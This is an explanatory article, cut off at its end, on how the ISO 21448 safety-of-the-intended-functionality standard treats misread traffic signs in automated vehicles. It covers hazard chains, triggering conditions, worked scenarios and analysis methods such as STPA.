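# Misread Traffic Signs under ISO 21448, the Standard for Safety of the Intended Functionality

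## Sign recognition in cars and what ISO 21448 covers

ISO 21448 is the international standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles. It defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by gaps in a function's specification or limits in its technical performance (ISO, 2022). These hazards can arise without a fault in the car. For example, a working camera running bug-free software can still mistake a 30 sign for an 80 sign, and a car that acts on the reading will drive too fast. Traffic signs are a convenient case for studying the standard because they are simple objects with a fixed design, and the consequences of an error range from a wrong number on the dashboard to a car crossing a junction without stopping.

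### From camera image to speed limit

Sign recognition starts with a camera, usually behind the windscreen, that photographs the road many times a second. A neural network searches each image for signs and draws a box around each one it finds, a step called detection. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the chipmaker Qualcomm and reports that a sign 200 metres away can occupy as little as 10 by 10 pixels. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car covers that distance in under seven seconds. Most published systems use only the camera. The Qualcomm pipeline adds lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. A sign's reflective coating returns laser light strongly, which shows the system where in the image to look for a sign, even in the dark.

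The classifier determines what a sign means by assigning it a type from a list its developers drew up. If the sign's type isn't on the list, the classifier can only mislabel the sign or fail to recognize it. Electronic message boards need separate treatment because their text changes. The roadworks system in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) runs character recognition on these boards and looks for digits together with words like "Speed Limit" or "MPH".

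A single image is weak evidence, since a lorry may cover the sign or a bump in the road may blur it. Tracking therefore links the boxes from one frame to the next. Standard trackers assume that objects move across the image at constant speed, but a sign grows and slides towards the edge faster and faster as the car approaches. Lazar and colleagues therefore run two motion models side by side, one assuming constant acceleration and the other a constant rate of change of acceleration. On sequences they chose for difficult driving conditions, the detector alone found 73% of the signs, and 66% of its detections were real. The full tracker raised these figures to 74% and 71%, so most of the gain came from removing false detections.

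Tracking also lets the software compare readings of the same sign across frames. The roadworks system accepts a speed limit only after it has followed the sign for at least 15 frames (half a second at 30 frames per second) and at least 80% of the readings agree. This removes intermittent errors but not errors that repeat in every frame, which an unfamiliar sign design tends to produce.

A car can read a sign correctly and still adopt the wrong speed limit if the sign belongs to an exit lane or a parallel road. Lazar and colleagues use software that checks whether each sign is relevant. It discards signs that face away from the car or stand more than 100 metres ahead, compares the positions of the rest with lane geometry from a map, and then checks whether their content applies to the car's own path. It also labels signs as readable or unreadable, estimates how much of each sign is hidden,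 and flags any small speed-limit disc that is part of a larger board.

Many cars also compare the camera's result with a speed limit stored in a digital map. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025), a guideline for the industry body Traveller Information Services Association, describes the two inputs as complementary and calls the combination a "fused" system. When the two disagree, a recital in EU law gives real numerical speed-limit signs precedence over any other information in the vehicle (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). That is sensible at roadworks, where the map is often out of date. But a design that always prefers the camera's result will also use a misread sign instead of a correct map.

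The most common use of sign recognition is intelligent speed assistance, which the EU has required in all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to show the driver the limit and either to warn of speeding or to hold the speed down. For a numerical sign in good condition, the system must determine the limit no later than two seconds after the car passes it. The driver can switch the system off, but it comes back on at the next start. If no limit is available, the display may show an assumed one with a question mark beside it, and if the system fails or something blocks its sensor, a warning light comes on. A misread sign triggers neither signal, because the system has a limit to show and no part of it has failed. In a car with more automation, the same reading goes to the software that plans the car's movements,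 which uses it to set the speed or to stop at a stop sign.

### Who has to notice the error

Whether a misread sign causes harm depends a good deal on whether a person is watching. SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, in its document J3016. ISO 21448 uses the same levels, and the last column below applies them to signs.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback if something goes wrong | Who is in a position to catch a misread sign |
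|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | System |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | System, on any road and in any conditions |

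Up to Level 2, the driver is the safeguard against misread signs. A driver who passes a 30 sign and feels the car speed up is supposed to brake. According to van der Laan and colleagues' summary, United Nations rules for advanced Level 2 systems require the car to continuously display the limit it has determined, so that the driver can compare it with the sign. This safeguard works only if the driver is paying attention, and ISO counts a driver who stops paying attention as foreseeable misuse that the manufacturer has to take into account.

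A misread sign becomes harder to catch at Level 3, where the user may be occupied with something else and has to take over when the situation requires it. A system that has misread a sign usually has no internal evidence of the error, so it does not prompt the user. BSI's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the British edition of the standard's predecessor, recommends that designers consider this case, in which a subsystem reports a wrong value with high confidence. Low-confidence values are less of a concern because the system can be designed to ignore them. The EU regulation also permits speed assistance to switch itself off without telling the driver while an automated system controls the car's speed, which can remove a display that might have exposed the error. From Level 4 upwards, the safety concept does not include a human, so any check on the sign reading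 has to come from the vehicle's own equipment.

### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

Three standards divide up the ways in which a car's electronics can cause an accident.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, deals with faults. If a memory cell in the camera's processor fails and turns a stored 50 into an 80, ISO 26262 applies, because the camera recognised the sign correctly and the hardware then corrupted the result. It would also apply if a programming error had corrupted the result. The series is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as designed. Part 9, for example, expressly excludes the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems, which is how well they work when they have no faults.

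ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, which ISO 26262 leaves out. One of its examples is an uncommon road sign that the developers left out of the specification, so the system cannot process it properly. The car misinterprets the road even though every component works as designed. The gap between the standards matters in practice because ISO 26262 classifies components by the risk that their faults pose. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points to perception modules in the lowest class, which requires only ordinary quality management. Such a module can misidentify objects under certain conditions and create a hazard without any hardware fault. A team that relied only on the module's ISO 26262 rating would have no reason to check for that hazard.

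ISO 21448 covers missing sign types separately from the systematic faults in ISO 26262 because the two problems need different measures. ISO concedes that a missing sign type can also be read as a design error, which ISO 26262 would already cover as a systematic fault. Engineers find a programming error by checking the software against its specification, but that check passes when the specification itself is incomplete, or when a neural network meets its specified accuracy and still fails in low sun.

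ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. For example, ISO/SAE 21434 applies if an intruder breaks into the car's internal network and changes the camera's speed limit reading from 50 to 80.

ISO's own overview separates the three fields less clearly than these examples do. It assigns the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including weather and "passive infrastructure", which surely includes traffic signs, to both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. It assigns attacks that exploit the vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. A sign that someone has altered with paint or stickers is part of the surroundings, but it may also be an attack, even though nobody has touched the vehicle.

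The lower end of the scope is also somewhat unclear. ISO 21448 applies to functions that need awareness of the surroundings to be safe and get it from complex sensors and algorithms, "especially" emergency intervention systems and automation from Level 1 to Level 5. A car that acts on the signs it reads clearly qualifies. A manufacturer could argue either way about a display that only shows the driver the speed limit.

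### The four scenario areas

The standard's basic idea is to sort driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether the car's behaviour in it is hazardous. The 2019 text uses the terms "safe" and "unsafe" for scenarios, but ISO had changed "unsafe" to "hazardous" by the 2021 draft.

Area 1 holds known scenarios that the car handles safely, such as a clean 50 sign in daylight. Area 2 holds known hazardous scenarios. If tests show that the camera misses stop signs against a low sun and the car drives on, that scenario belongs in Area 2. Area 3 holds hazardous scenarios that the team has not thought of, such as the camera mistaking a number on a billboard for a speed limit. Area 4 holds unknown scenarios that would be harmless, which the standard does not address further. A misread sign does not by itself make a scenario hazardous. For example,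 a car that reads a 100 sign as 90 on an empty road does little more than annoy its driver.

Developers are to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. A scenario moves from Area 2 to Area 1 when engineers improve the function, such as by fitting a better camera, or restrict its use, such as by keeping it off roads where the problem occurs. Design measures can also shrink Area 3, since a second, independent sensor may keep the car safe in a scenario that nobody foresaw. Developers also search for Area 3 scenarios through systematic analysis and testing. Each hazardous scenario they find moves into Area 2, so the list of known problems grows at first.

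The 2019 text describes the areas as a mental model and suggests picturing the size of each as the proportion of scenarios it contains. Developers can estimate this proportion for Area 2. Nobody can count the scenarios in Area 3, so the goal there is for developers to minimise the area as far as they can "with an acceptable level of effort". The four-area model does not define how much effort is acceptable.

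The standard turns this idea into a procedure. ISO publishes the introduction, scope and definitions for free, but only the titles of the later clauses, so readers without the full text depend on papers that describe it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes nine clauses that contain the required activities. Developers specify the function (Clause 5), identify hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable (Clause 6), and search for weaknesses and the conditions that expose them (Clause 7). If the result is not good enough, they modify the function (Clause 8) and begin again. Otherwise, they plan their tests (Clause 9), evaluate known scenarios (Clause 10) and unknown ones (Clause 11), and argue for release (Clause 12). The recommended methods for unknown scenarios include exploratory driving on real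 roads and long-term tests with a fleet. Clause 13 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring the function once customers are using it.

### History and legal status

ISO first issued the standard in January 2019 as a 54-page Publicly Available Specification, a provisional type of document. It concentrated on Levels 1 and 2 of driving automation and could be used at higher levels, with a warning that additional measures might be needed. A company claiming compliance had to meet only the stated objectives of its clauses. ISO has since withdrawn this version.

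National standards bodies voted on a full draft between January and April 2021, and the first edition of ISO 21448 appeared in June 2022. It is 181 pages long, more than three times the length of its predecessor. It extends the scope to all levels of driving automation, revises the definitions to clarify how a hazard arises, and adds the clause on monitoring after release.

A second edition is in preparation. DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of the project to 14 October 2025, the same day ISO marked the first edition as due for revision. The latest recorded step was on 3 July 2026, when ISO began studying a working draft (stage 20.20), so the national bodies have not yet voted on it. The first edition was published seventeen months after its vote opened. At a similar pace, the 2022 edition will remain valid until at least the end of 2027. The scope registered for the new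 edition is the same as in 2022 and still excludes cybersecurity threats, though it can change at this stage.

ISO standards are voluntary, so a carmaker follows ISO 21448 by choice unless a contract or a regulation requires it. A carmaker can also require it in the contract with its camera supplier. On the cover of the 2021 draft, ISO asked reviewers to bear in mind that national regulations might refer to the finished standard. BSI warns in its edition of the 2019 text that following a British Standard gives no immunity from legal obligations. The EU's rules on speed assistance, by contrast, bind manufacturers in every member state. A car that takes longer than two seconds to register an ordinary speed-limit sign in good condition can fail its type-approval, whether or not its maker has applied ISO 21448.

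## How a misread sign becomes a hazard in the standard's model

ISO 21448 explains an accident in a fault-free car as a chain of causes from a condition on the road to an injury. The table traces this chain for a car on a residential street that misreads a 30 sign as an 80 sign in low sun.

| Link | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A specific condition of the driving scenario that activates a weakness in the system | Low sun on a 30 sign |
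| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification or a limit of technical performance | The classifier confuses 3 and 8 in glare |
| Output insufficiency | The wrong or missing output of one element | The sign recogniser reports 80 |
| Hazardous behaviour | Behaviour of the whole vehicle that can lead to harm | The car speeds up to 80 |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm that this behaviour creates | The car is too fast to stop for people in the road |
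| Hazardous event | The hazard together with conditions in which it can lead to harm | A child steps into the road ahead |
| Harm | Injury or damage to a person's health | The car hits the child |

The sequence from misread sign to harm can stop at any step. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give the example of a neural network encountering a type of sign it has never seen, one that requires the car to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the output is wrong but the car still stops. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) contrasts two errors its classifiers often made. Reading a 20 limit as 70 could make a car speed dangerously, while mistaking a school crossing sign for a cycle crossing sign matters much less, because both mean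 the driver should watch out. A classifier's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a car will behave dangerously.

The standard applies the model at two levels. A weakness in one element, such as the sign recogniser, produces an output insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behaviour either alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements. A weakness at the vehicle level leads to hazardous behaviour directly. For example, if the requirements have the car speed up as soon as it detects a higher limit, before it reaches the sign, the car breaks the current limit even though every element works correctly.

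In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Putze, Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center point out that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and both kinds of insufficiency rely on the term. Trying to work out its meaning from those definitions is therefore circular. The researchers suggest defining a hazard as any potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. They also find two possible readings of "hazardous event", either something that happens at a point in time or a combination of circumstances that may last. The choice of reading affects how such events are counted. A car that drives through a village at 80 past four groups of pedestrians might have caused one hazardous event or four.

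### Specification or performance

ISO 21448 divides functional insufficiencies into insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls these incomplete requirements and technical limitations.

ISO's example of an insufficiency of specification is an uncommon road sign that the developers left out. The camera may capture such a sign perfectly, so a better camera would not help. The developers have to add the sign to their requirements and teach the system what it means. ISO's definition describes the specification as "possibly incomplete", so a specification that is complete but wrong can also be insufficient. The specification includes requirements that engineers derive during development, even if their company keeps them in a database and would not call them a specification.

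A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range at which a camera can resolve digits. With neural networks, it can look the same from outside as an insufficiency of specification. For example, a car may drive past a rare sign without reacting because the sign was on the developers' list but not in the training images, which is a performance insufficiency, or because the sign was missing from the list, which is an insufficiency of specification.

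ISO also distinguishes insufficiencies by whether they can cause hazardous behaviour on their own. A single-point insufficiency leads directly to such behaviour once a triggering condition occurs, while a multiple-point insufficiency does so only in conjunction with insufficiencies in other elements. Whether a weakness in sign recognition is single-point or multiple-point depends on the car's architecture. In a car that relies on its camera alone, the weakness is single-point. If the car adopts a higher limit only when its map agrees, the weakness is multiple-point, because the map must also be wrong for the car to adopt a limit that is too high. If the car has a map but always uses the camera's reading when the two disagree, the weakness is still single-point, because the map can't prevent the error.

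### Misuse and the sign mistaken for a car

In another of ISO's examples, a driver in town switches on a function intended for the highway, and the car neither detects nor reacts to a STOP sign. ISO calls this direct misuse, because the driver's action helps cause the hazardous behaviour. The misuse is the triggering condition or part of it. This can happen even when the sign is clean and in full view, because the function may never have needed to recognise stop signs on the roads it was built for. It is therefore not enough for a manufacturer to show that the function reads every sign in its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is specified to work. The manufacturer also has to consider what happens when someone uses the function elsewhere.

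Indirect misuse worsens the consequences of a system's hazardous behaviour without causing that behaviour. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep while a Level 2 system steers. The system would have made the same error with an attentive driver, who could have corrected it. Such accidents typically involve two insufficiencies, one in the driving function and one in the equipment that should have detected the driver's inattention. For signs, this kind of accident requires a misread limit, an inattentive driver and a monitoring camera that fails to detect the inattention. These conditions may not be independent, because low sun can wash out a sign and also lead the driver to put on sunglasses that hide their eyes from the camera.

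ISO's third sign example concerns a function that does not read signs. On a highway, an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. ISO attributes this to a performance insufficiency, such as low perception accuracy or misclassification. It names the triggering condition as "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification", rather than the sign itself. That circumstance might be a large sign on the outside of a bend that is briefly directly in front of the car. Testing only the sign recogniser would miss this hazard, because the braking system processes the sign only as an object in the road.

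### A limit for the exit lane

Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway, and a sign beside the exit lane shows 60. The camera reads the sign correctly, but the software that decides which signs apply to the car assigns it to the main carriageway. This wrong assignment is the output insufficiency. A test of the classifier would miss it because the sign was read correctly.

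The planning software is unlikely to catch the error. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, analyse a motorway planner that receives speed limits and traffic signs as part of a map every 50 milliseconds. They assume that this map is always fully accurate and require the planner to obey it. The assumption lets a supplier develop the planner before knowing which car it will go into, but the carmaker has to confirm that the map is accurate when fitting the planner. If nobody does, the planner obeys the misread sign, as specified, and slows the car to 60.

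When a car misreads a sign and brakes on an open motorway, the braking is the hazardous behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, list unintended hard braking among the hazardous behaviours of automated speed control, and the corresponding hazard is a vehicle hitting the car from behind. This becomes a hazardous event when a lorry is following closely. The same mistake can make a car on a slow service road speed, if it adopts the limit of the motorway next to it.

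The developers' requirements determine whether the cause is specification or performance. If the developers required the car to adopt the last limit it passed, the software worked as specified and the specification is insufficient. If they required the car to match each sign to a lane, and its position estimate is a few metres out, the cause is performance. The triggering condition is the sign's position relative to the road layout, combined with the lane the car is in, and need not involve the weather.

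An observer would struggle to tell these causes apart. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) watched more than ten hours of public road-test videos and compared the road with what the cars' displays showed. They grouped the errors into sixteen types of output insufficiency, partly because finding the causes would have required inside knowledge of each system. They list wrong sign recognition, wrong localisation and a wrong map as separate types, but any of them could make a car display a limit of 60 when it should be driving at 120.

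### A plate that the system cannot read

Many signs have a smaller plate underneath that restricts when or to whom they apply. For example, a motorway with a limit of 130 may have an 80 sign with a plate that says "when wet". A system could read the 80 but not the plate.

The car's behavior then depends on how the developers handle unreadable plates. If the system ignores them, it always applies the 80 limit. This is correct in rain but slower than necessary in dry weather, which can be a hazard in fast traffic. If the system discards any sign with a plate it can't read, the car behaves correctly in dry weather but drives at 130 in the rain. The triggering condition for this error is the combination of the sign and the rain, since neither would cause it alone.

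With a "trucks only" plate, the condition is the sign together with the type of vehicle, and the weather is irrelevant. A car that ignores the plate slows down unnecessarily, and a truck that discards the sign drives too fast. ISO's model allows for such a condition because its definition of a scene can include aspects of the vehicle itself.

The most likely cause in both cases is an insufficiency of specification. A classifier cannot read plates that its developers left off its list of sign types. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes newer methods that break a sign into its components and interpret the text. Once the requirements cover plates, if the car fails to read one because the letters are too small for the camera, for example, that is a performance problem. Besides reading the plate, the car has to know whether the road is wet, and Fu and colleagues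 list wrong weather classification as a separate output insufficiency.

Rain affects this chain in several ways. It brings the limit into force, can blur the camera image, and makes the road slippery, which lengthens the braking distance. Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate such effects by asking two questions about every condition in a scenario: does it change what the system's sensors, maps or radio messages deliver, and does it influence whether hazardous behaviour leads to harm? For a camera-based system, road friction does not change the input but does influence whether harm follows. The colour of an obstacle changes the image but not the consequences of a collision. Only conditions that affect the input can be triggering conditions. Under this scheme, drops on the lens can help to trigger the error, while the slippery road makes its consequences worse.

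### A stop sign behind foliage

A car approaches a junction at 50 km/h. Leaves cover most of the stop sign, so the recogniser does not detect it and the car fails to stop. The sign is unread, and the hazardous behaviour is an omission. Putze and colleagues stress that omissions are an important share of hazardous behaviour. The hazardous event occurs if there is crossing traffic. A driver supervising the car might not prevent it, since the leaves hide the sign from people too.

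If an attentive person could still recognise a partly covered sign, the cause of the misreading is a performance insufficiency. *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025) describes partial covering as one of the main difficulties in sign recognition and examines whether a network trained only on fully visible signs can cope with it. Developers can measure how much covering a network can handle. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets up a test in which a rectangle covers from 0 to 90% of each sign, to imitate trees, pedestrians and other vehicles. The rectangle is only a rough substitute for leaves, which have gaps and move in the wind.

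If the leaves cover the whole sign, no camera could read it. It is more useful to treat this case as a gap in the specification than as a technical limitation. The requirements let the car drive as if a junction without a visible stop sign had no stop sign. Developers could instead require the car to check a map or approach such junctions slowly.

The triggering condition is again a combination, here of the stop sign, the leaves in front of it and perhaps poor light. When a system misses an object, Czarnecki and Kuwajima include in the triggering condition both the object and whatever else contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

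Leaves rarely hide a sign for the whole approach, so the hazard also depends on when the car first recognises the sign. At 50 km/h, a car that has to stop at the sign needs to brake at 2.4 m/s² if it recognises the sign from 40 metres away, and at 4.8 m/s² from 20 metres. From 12 metres it needs about 8 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop on a dry road. If the software waits for half a second of consistent readings, as the roadworks system does for speed limits, the car travels another 7 metres before it brakes. The sign then has to be readable from at least 19 metres away for the car to start braking at 12 metres.

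### Errors that last

ISO's model has no concept for this kind of timing. It links an insufficiency to a wrong output and the wrong output to hazardous behaviour, but a camera produces many outputs a second and most isolated errors do no harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima add timing in a refinement called STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model), which replaces the single wrong output with a hazardous error sequence, a series of errors over time that causes hazardous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of these sequences, such as all those in which the system misses an obstacle for more than a certain total time. A hazardous behaviour pattern does the same for vehicle-level deviations such as missing or insufficient braking.

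In the worked example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and starts to brake gently in good time. A mathematical model then calculates whether the car can still stop if its braking is interrupted. With a maximum braking rate of 8 m/s², interruptions that add up to less than 1.97 seconds never cause a collision, because the car can make up for them by braking harder afterwards. If the total is longer, whether the car collides depends on when the interruptions occur. Two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s in one case, and a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result.

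This gives developers a more useful requirement than an error rate alone. A recogniser that misses one frame in ten at random may be safe, while one that misses fewer frames overall but loses a stop sign for the last 30 metres is not. The total duration of the errors is a less suitable measure for speed limits, where the value that the software settles on as the car passes the sign matters most. A car that loses sight of an obstacle can correct itself when the obstacle reappears, but the camera cannot see a speed-limit sign again after the car has passed it, so a wrong reading can stay in force until the next sign.

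### Insufficiency or systematic fault

The model depends on engineers being able to tell a functional insufficiency from a fault, which ISO 26262 covers. This is often easy. Conrad and Schildbach treat a planner's wrong report of its own calculation status as a functional safety problem, because the cause is a software fault. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German analysis of triggering conditions, began with 103 causal scenarios and kept 55 as potentially relevant to ISO 21448. Most of the causes it removed were errors and failures in control units or communication networks.

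Deteriorating sensors are harder to assign to one standard. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that miscalibration due to ageing may fall under either standard, depending on the safety analysis. In the exit-lane case, a camera that has slowly shifted in its mount could cause the software to put the 60 sign in the wrong lane. A cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both standards, because the crack is a hardware fault and the condensation is an environmental effect.

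A more basic objection is that ISO defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality. If the specification requires the car to read a 30 sign correctly in low sun and it reads 80, the car has deviated from its specification, which looks like a malfunction under ISO 26262. Werling, Faller and colleagues make a similar point about pedestrians in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025), remarking that the intended behaviour is certainly not to overlook one. Their paper describes the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

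ISO's reply in the standard's introduction, which applies to missing sign types, is that an insufficiency needs different measures even if it can be read as a systematic fault. ISO adds that drawing up requirements can include aspects of both standards.

BMW's experience partly supports this reply. Werling and colleagues find that ISO 26262's principle of resolving every identified error does not suit perception, since intensive testing will always turn up cases that violate a detection requirement. But they doubt that different measures justify two separate frameworks. Keeping the two sets of documents consistent takes extra work, the standards partly overlap, and neither may cover some responsibilities. They consider the division workable at Level 2 and below, because the driver can deal with most remaining errors. From Level 3 upwards, the same perception components have to meet high demands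 on both faults and performance, and much of the development work is identical. BMW therefore used a single framework for both.

The statistics also depend on where engineers draw the line between faults and insufficiencies. Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 cases from 2021 in which self-driving test cars in California had left automated mode, and attributed five times as many to insufficiencies as to faults. They counted a case as a fault only if the company's report clearly said so. Many reports were ambiguous, so some of the cases attributed to insufficiencies may have been faults.

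## Finding the conditions that make a system misread signs

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 covers the search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, which its headings divide into planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. For a car that acts on signs, developers would examine the software that turns a speed limit into a target speed, the camera and sign recogniser, and drivers' use of the function outside its ODD.

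Developers then estimate whether the car's response to each condition would be acceptable. ISO calls a triggering condition "potential" until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour, and much of the output of Clause 7 is therefore a list of candidates.

### Two directions of analysis

Developers can start from a known weakness and look for scenes that expose it. Suppose a classifier confuses 3 and 8 when the gaps in the digits close up. They would list everything that could close those gaps in the image, such as glare, a drop of water on the windscreen, dirt on the sign or motion blur.

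The team can also start from a scene and ask which weaknesses it might expose. A motorway construction site on a rainy night may have temporary signs, permanent signs that workers have covered, flashing lights and reflections on the road. The team considers how each of these could affect the camera, the recogniser, the lane assignment and the map comparison. This can reveal previously unknown weaknesses, but only in scenes the team thinks of.

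Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the 2019 text to a generic Level 3 motorway system in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA. They first derived conditions from the known limits of the sensors and algorithms, then used a list of scenario variables to look for more. They found ten conditions for the camera, six for the radar, four for satellite positioning and maps, and others for the algorithms.

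The study concerned lane markings and other vehicles, not signs, but several of its camera entries also apply to signs, including obstructions, poor light, reflections and low contrast. The outdated map entry does too. The algorithm entries are less useful. One is that the software may mistake an exit ramp for a continuation of the lane. Under the 2022 definitions, that mistake is an output insufficiency, and the triggering condition would be whatever made the ramp look like the lane. A tester who knows only the mistake can't tell which ramps to test.

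### Conditions that affect signs

The table lists twenty potential triggering conditions for sign recognition, excluding deliberately altered signs. Determining how often each condition causes an error requires measurement.

| Group | Condition | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The sign | Faded or dirty face | The digits lose contrast and look alike |
| | Bent or twisted panel | The sign looks too narrow or distorted to detect |
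| | Non-standard design | The classifier assigns the closest type on its list |
| | Electronic display | The lamps flicker, and some frames show only part of the number |
| Its placement | Exit lane or parallel road | The car adopts a limit meant for other traffic |
| | Roadworks | The car follows the permanent limit instead of the temporary one |
| | Speed-limit sticker on a truck | The car takes the truck's maximum speed for the road's limit |
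| | Sign far to the side or high up | The sign leaves the image before its digits are large enough to read |
| The surroundings | Low sun or other glare | Part of the sign is washed out |
| | Rain, spray or fog | The image is blurred or pale |
| | Snow on the sign | The digits are hidden |
| | Leaves or a lorry in front | The sign goes unread |
| The vehicle | Dirty or distorting windscreen | The digits change shape in the image |
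| | Camera position and vibration | The image shakes, or the view is partly blocked |
| | High speed | The camera gets fewer usable frames |
| | Heavy load in the boot | The camera tilts, and the software misjudges where the sign stands |
| The rules | National variants | A 60 sign means km/h in Ireland but mph in Northern Ireland |
| | Time limits | The car applies a night-time limit all day |
| | Implied limits | A German town sign sets a limit of 50 without showing a number |
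| | Limits that end without a sign | The car keeps a limit that no longer applies |

ISO mentions the optical properties of the windscreen and the mounting of the sensor because both affect the camera's output, although neither is electronic. The conditions under "the rules" mostly expose gaps in the specification, and those under "the surroundings" mostly expose performance limits.

How finely to divide the conditions is a matter of judgement. The standard's annex separates rain, sleet, snowfall, lying snow, hail and fog, among others. A finer list gives testers more precise instructions but also more combinations to test.

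### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The method treats an accident as a failure of control, in which some part of the system gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one. ISO 21448 suggests STPA as one of several methods and includes an example in an annex.

Researchers at Technische Universität Braunschweig tried system-theoretic process analysis in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, part of a joint project with Volkswagen. They added a fifth step, for triggering conditions, to the usual four. For a function that sets a car's speed from signs, the steps would be as follows.

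1. The analysts write down the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is injury, and one hazard is a car that is too fast for the road.
2. They draw the control structure. The camera feeds the recogniser, which feeds the speed controller, which commands the engine and brakes. Wheel sensors report the actual speed back to the controller.
3. They take each command and apply a fixed set of guide words to it, asking whether it would be unsafe if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration.
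4. For each unsafe command, they describe loss scenarios that explain how it could come about.
5. They look for conditions on the road that could set off each scenario, and record the insufficiency that links the two.

The table applies steps 3 to 5 to a single command, the one that sets the target speed.

| Guide word | Unsafe command | Loss scenario | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The controller does not lower the target at a 30 sign | The recogniser reports no sign | A hedge covers the sign |
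| Wrong | The controller raises the target to 80 in a 30 zone | The recogniser reports 80 | Low sun shines on the sign |
| Too early or too late | The controller lowers the target well after the sign | The recogniser needs several matching frames and gets them late | Spray hides the sign until the car is close |
| Too long or too short | The controller raises the target before the roadworks end | The recogniser takes another sign for the end of the limit | A sign for the opposite carriageway faces the car |

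The Braunschweig study examined one hazard, a Level 4 car coming too close to a pedestrian, rather than misread signs. It considered two kinds of behaviour that could cause this hazard, failing to stop and leaving the lane. The researchers used guide words to identify 14 unsafe commands. They set aside two that involved errors by a remote operator and derived the 103 scenarios mentioned earlier from the other twelve. They linked the 55 scenarios that remained after filtering to 18 triggering conditions. Some conditions were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios to as many as 14 conditions. A sign function would probably show the same pattern, with low sun linked to missing, wrong and late commands. The standard stresses traceability so that an engineer who fixes one effect of low sun can find the others.

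The researchers also criticise the example in the standard for ending with "causal factors" without separating triggering conditions from insufficiencies and wrong outputs. Adee (2023) reproduces part of the example in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis supported by the supplier Bosch. In this part, a motorway pilot fails to brake before a collision, and the factors include a wrongly mounted sensor and a message delayed by a busy data bus. Neither factor would help a tester choose a road to test on, and an engineer could reasonably assign both to ISO 26262.

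STPA depends heavily on its first steps. It does not identify hazards, so the analysts have to supply them, and if they overlook a kind of hazardous behaviour, they also miss everything the later steps would have derived from it. A team that considered only speeding would never find that a misread exit sign can make a car brake on an open motorway. Other researchers have objected that the later steps amount to random brainstorming. The Braunschweig group disagrees, because the analysts look for causes of a specific unsafe command, but it leaves open whether anyone can adequately check how thorough an analysis was.

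### Searching data for conditions nobody listed

STPA relies on what experts can think of. A group at Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern developed a way to find conditions the experts missed, by searching for recorded scenes that their model explains badly. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a lidar system that detects vehicles, not signs.

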